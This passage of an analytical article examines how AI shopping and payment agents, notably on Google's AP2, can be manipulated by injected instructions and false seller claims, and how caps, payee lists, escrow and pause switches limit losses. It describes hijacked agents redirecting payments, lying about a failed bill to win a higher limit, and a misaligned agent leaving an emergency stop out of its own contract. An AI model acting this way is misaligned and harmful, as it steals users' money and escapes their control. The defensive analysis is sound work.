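|---|---|---|
| An instruction to look up another user's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 scenarios |
| An instruction to change the cart, its price or the payee | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 |
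| A false claim, such as that the cheaper product is discontinued | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 |

These are cheap models, and the researchers had improved the wording of the instructions over three rounds. The first round's rates were 32% and 14%. A better model can be much harder to fool, as the false claims worked only 1.2% of the time on Claude Opus 5. But more expensive models aren't always safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the claims 67.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 41.1%. The claims also worked in 30 of 30 and 29 of 30 trials on two agent frameworks unrelated to AP2, so the weakness comes from letting a model choose based on a seller's text, whichever payment protocol is used.

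Spending conditions could not have stopped the agent from looking up another user's payment methods, because it makes that request before any mandate exists. Google accepted this as a moderate-severity bug and was working on a fix.

AP2's conditions did stop some of the other attacks. The sample agent for users who are present leaves them empty, while the one for absent users fills in a list of payees and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues applied those two conditions to the bad purchases they had recorded from 27 models:

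| What had gone wrong | Cases | Effect of the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The money would go to the attacker | 634 | The payee list blocked all of them |
| The price had risen from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A maximum at the requested price blocked all of them |
| The cart contained an extra item at the same total | 597 | The maximum let all of them through |
| The agent had chosen a dearer product | 567 | A tight maximum blocked all of them, but a generous one wouldn't |

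Louck and colleagues also built their own defence, which compares the cart with what the shop displayed. It caught altered carts without blocking honest ones, but accepted all 68 carts in which a false claim had steered the choice, because those carts matched what the shop displayed. They therefore added a rule that the user must be asked before the agent buys anything more expensive than the cheapest matching product. The rule flagged all 68 carts. It also interrupted all 16 honest requests for a more expensive product in which the user had stated no budget, but none of the eight in which the user had stated one.

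They conclude that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions without weakening the protection. I doubt that the protection stays as strong. The rule can't distinguish an honest expensive choice from a corrupted one, so a $150 budget that prevents questions about the first would also prevent them about a $140 pair that a lie had promoted.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), another analysis of AP2, also concludes that a manipulated agent can produce a validly signed mandate for a purchase the user never intended, so an attacker may not need to forge one.

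### Cards, checkouts and payments between machines

Other schemes limit payments at different points.

| Scheme | How it limits a payment | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's and Mastercard's agent schemes | A substitute card number that the network can connect to an agent, plus the card's usual limits | The card networks have supported ChatGPT Wallet since November |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | A payment token for one merchant, with a maximum amount and an expiry time | It arrived with Instant Checkout in 2025, before OpenAI turned towards merchants' own apps |
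| AP2 (Google) | Conditions in a signed mandate | A specification and samples that use mock payment companies |
| x402 (Coinbase) | One payment for each request, within whatever the wallet allows | Early adopters at the start of the year |
| Machine Payments Protocol (Stripe and Tempo) | One-off charges, or a session that spends from a deposit | Live on Tempo's blockchain at the start of the year |

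Mastercard also has Verifiable Intent, which produces proof of what a user authorised. Louck and colleagues point out that this helps settle a dispute afterwards but doesn't prevent the purchase.

AP2 can also work inside the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through agents. UCP makes AP2 mandates optional, and they apply only if both the business and the shopping platform have declared support, so a purchase made through UCP may have no mandate.

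With the x402 payment protocol, an agent requests something from a website, receives the code 402, "Payment Required", with a price, then pays and repeats the request. This suits payments of a cent or less for data, where asking a person to approve each one would cost more than the data. But small payments add up if the agent gets stuck in a loop, and a cap of 50 euros a day would still allow 5,000 payments of one cent.

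The Machine Payments Protocol lets a service charge for each request or through a session. In a session, the agent deposits money in escrow, where neither side can freely take it, and sends signed vouchers as it uses the service. The deposit limits what that session can cost. The service can also tie a payment to the exact contents of a request, so that nobody can reuse the payment for an altered request. Mao and colleagues considered the protocol the most mature of the agent payment protocols they examined, as of early 2026.

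### Twelve paths from a weakness to a loss

Mao and colleagues reviewed 142 papers, protocol documents and reports. They divided an agent's financial system into eight layers, such as its reasoning, its tools, the custody of its keys, and settlement, where money changes hands. For each of the 56 ordered pairs of layers, they asked whether an attack on the first could cause harm in the second while bypassing the second's own defences. They kept the paths for which they had direct evidence and generalised others that kept recurring, which left 12 paths.

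Each path has at least one work listed as direct evidence, meaning a confirmed incident, a working demonstration or an experiment. None of the paths is assessed for whether a payment cap would help, but the descriptions allow a rough answer.

| Attack path | Works listed as direct evidence | Would a cap outside the agent limit the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text triggers a payment | 3 | Yes |
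| A tool's false data corrupts a decision | 3 | Yes |
| A tool changes a payment after a correct decision | 3 | Yes |
| A corrupted plugin or dependency alters transactions | 2 | Yes, if the plugin can't alter the cap |
| Injected text gets at the signing key | 1 | Yes in a smart-contract wallet, no in an ordinary one |
| A backdoor in the model defeats the spending check | 1 | Yes, if the check doesn't use the model |
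| A counterparty exploits the agent in negotiation | 2 | Partly, since each bad deal may be small |
| Slightly false price data builds up a bad position | 2 | Partly, if there is also a cap on the total |
| Dishonest evaluators release money from escrow | 2 | Partly, by limiting what goes into escrow |
| Fake identities manipulate a market | 1 | Hardly, since each agent can stay within its cap |
| Many small payments avoid money-laundering checks | 1 | No, since small payments are the method |
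| A regulatory gap allows laundering | 1 | Hardly |

The evidence is less solid than the table suggests. Some of the works it lists as direct are protocol documents. Both works listed as direct for dishonest evaluators describe escrow systems, and they show how such a theft could happen but not that it has. Mao and colleagues call the dishonest-evaluator path, the backdoor and the regulatory gap more speculative. They think injected payments, false data, altered payments and corrupted plugins are the most immediate risks, and a cap helps with all four.

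Two people independently classified a sample of 30 items by layer, but both filled in the labels for only 17. They agreed closely on those 17, with a score of 0.87 where 1 is perfect agreement.

Mao and colleagues compare payment protocols and find that none protects the agent's own decisions, which they treat as outside the protocols' scope. No single protocol covers all of authorisation, trust between agents, market manipulation and legal compliance. Escrow can also add a weak point. In the Virtuals protocol, a third agent, the evaluator, judges whether a seller has delivered before the money moves, so a bribed or hijacked evaluator could approve worthless work.

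AP2's own documents are a better guide to it than the review. Mao and colleagues describe AP2 as a research proposal and say it includes escrow, but version 0.2 is a published specification whose payment conditions don't include escrow.

### Can somebody pull the plug?

A published smart contract keeps running even if its agent is shut down, so it needs its own emergency stop. This is usually a pause switch that the contract checks before each payment. Whoever writes the contract has to include the switch before publishing it, so a misaligned agent that writes its own contract could leave it out.

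A pause also has to come in time. Ethereum adds a new block of transactions about every 12 seconds, and a thief may need only one transaction to empty a contract, so no person can react fast enough. Without a delay on payments, a pause mostly protects whatever the first theft left behind. If the contract holds each large payment for 24 hours, its owner has a realistic chance to notice the theft and pause the contract before the money leaves.

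Mao and colleagues recommend *circuit breakers*, which stop activity automatically when something looks wrong. Suppose a contract holds $100,000 and stops paying once $5,000 has left within an hour. If only a person can restart it, a thief gets at most $5,000. If it restarts by itself every hour and the owner sleeps for eight hours, the thief could get $40,000.

The switch creates its own risks. If one person holds the key, anyone who steals it can freeze everybody's money. Requiring several people to agree makes this less likely but slows the response. An attacker may also trip a circuit breaker on purpose, for example to keep a trading agent from selling while prices fall. These risks seem acceptable for a contract that holds one owner's money, since the owner would usually prefer frozen money to stolen money, but they are more serious for a contract that thousands of people use.

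AP2's nearest equivalent is the expiry time. The specification recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, and the documentation's sample mandate lasts an hour. The specification also advises agent developers to let users manage active mandates, but doesn't define how users could do this from a separate wallet. If the agent's own app is compromised, the user may have to wait for the mandate to expire.

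### Why people raise the limit

A cap of 50 euros a day would have protected most of the 3,000 euros, but it would also have stopped the agent from paying the 84-euro electricity bill. The user would have to raise the cap to at least 84 euros, and three days of theft could then cost 252 euros.

In an example from AP2's documentation, a user asks an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. Nearly every limit conflicts with this task. A low cap would block the purchase, a delay or second signature may mean missing the tickets, and a payee list works only if the user knows the seller in advance. Payee lists suit rent and regular bills much better than shopping, where the aim is often to find a new seller. Second signatures are also a problem for fast trading, because the price can move before the other signer responds.

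A single daily cap has to be high enough for the largest payment the agent will ever make. If someone usually spends 20 euros a day but occasionally pays 600 for a flight, the cap has to be 600 euros to allow the flight. A thief could then take 1,800 euros in three days, although the user would normally spend only 60 in that time.

People probably raise limits because they notice when a limit blocks a payment they wanted, but not when it prevents a theft. They also have little reason to lower the limit again after a large purchase such as a flight. A hijacked agent could exploit this by reporting that a bill payment had failed and asking for a higher limit, which would sound reasonable.

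A temporary exception would be much safer than a permanently higher limit. The user could allow one payment of up to 600 euros to a named airline before midnight, while the limit of 20 euros a day still applied to everything else. A hijacked agent might still buy the wrong flight, but it couldn't send the 600 euros to a stranger.
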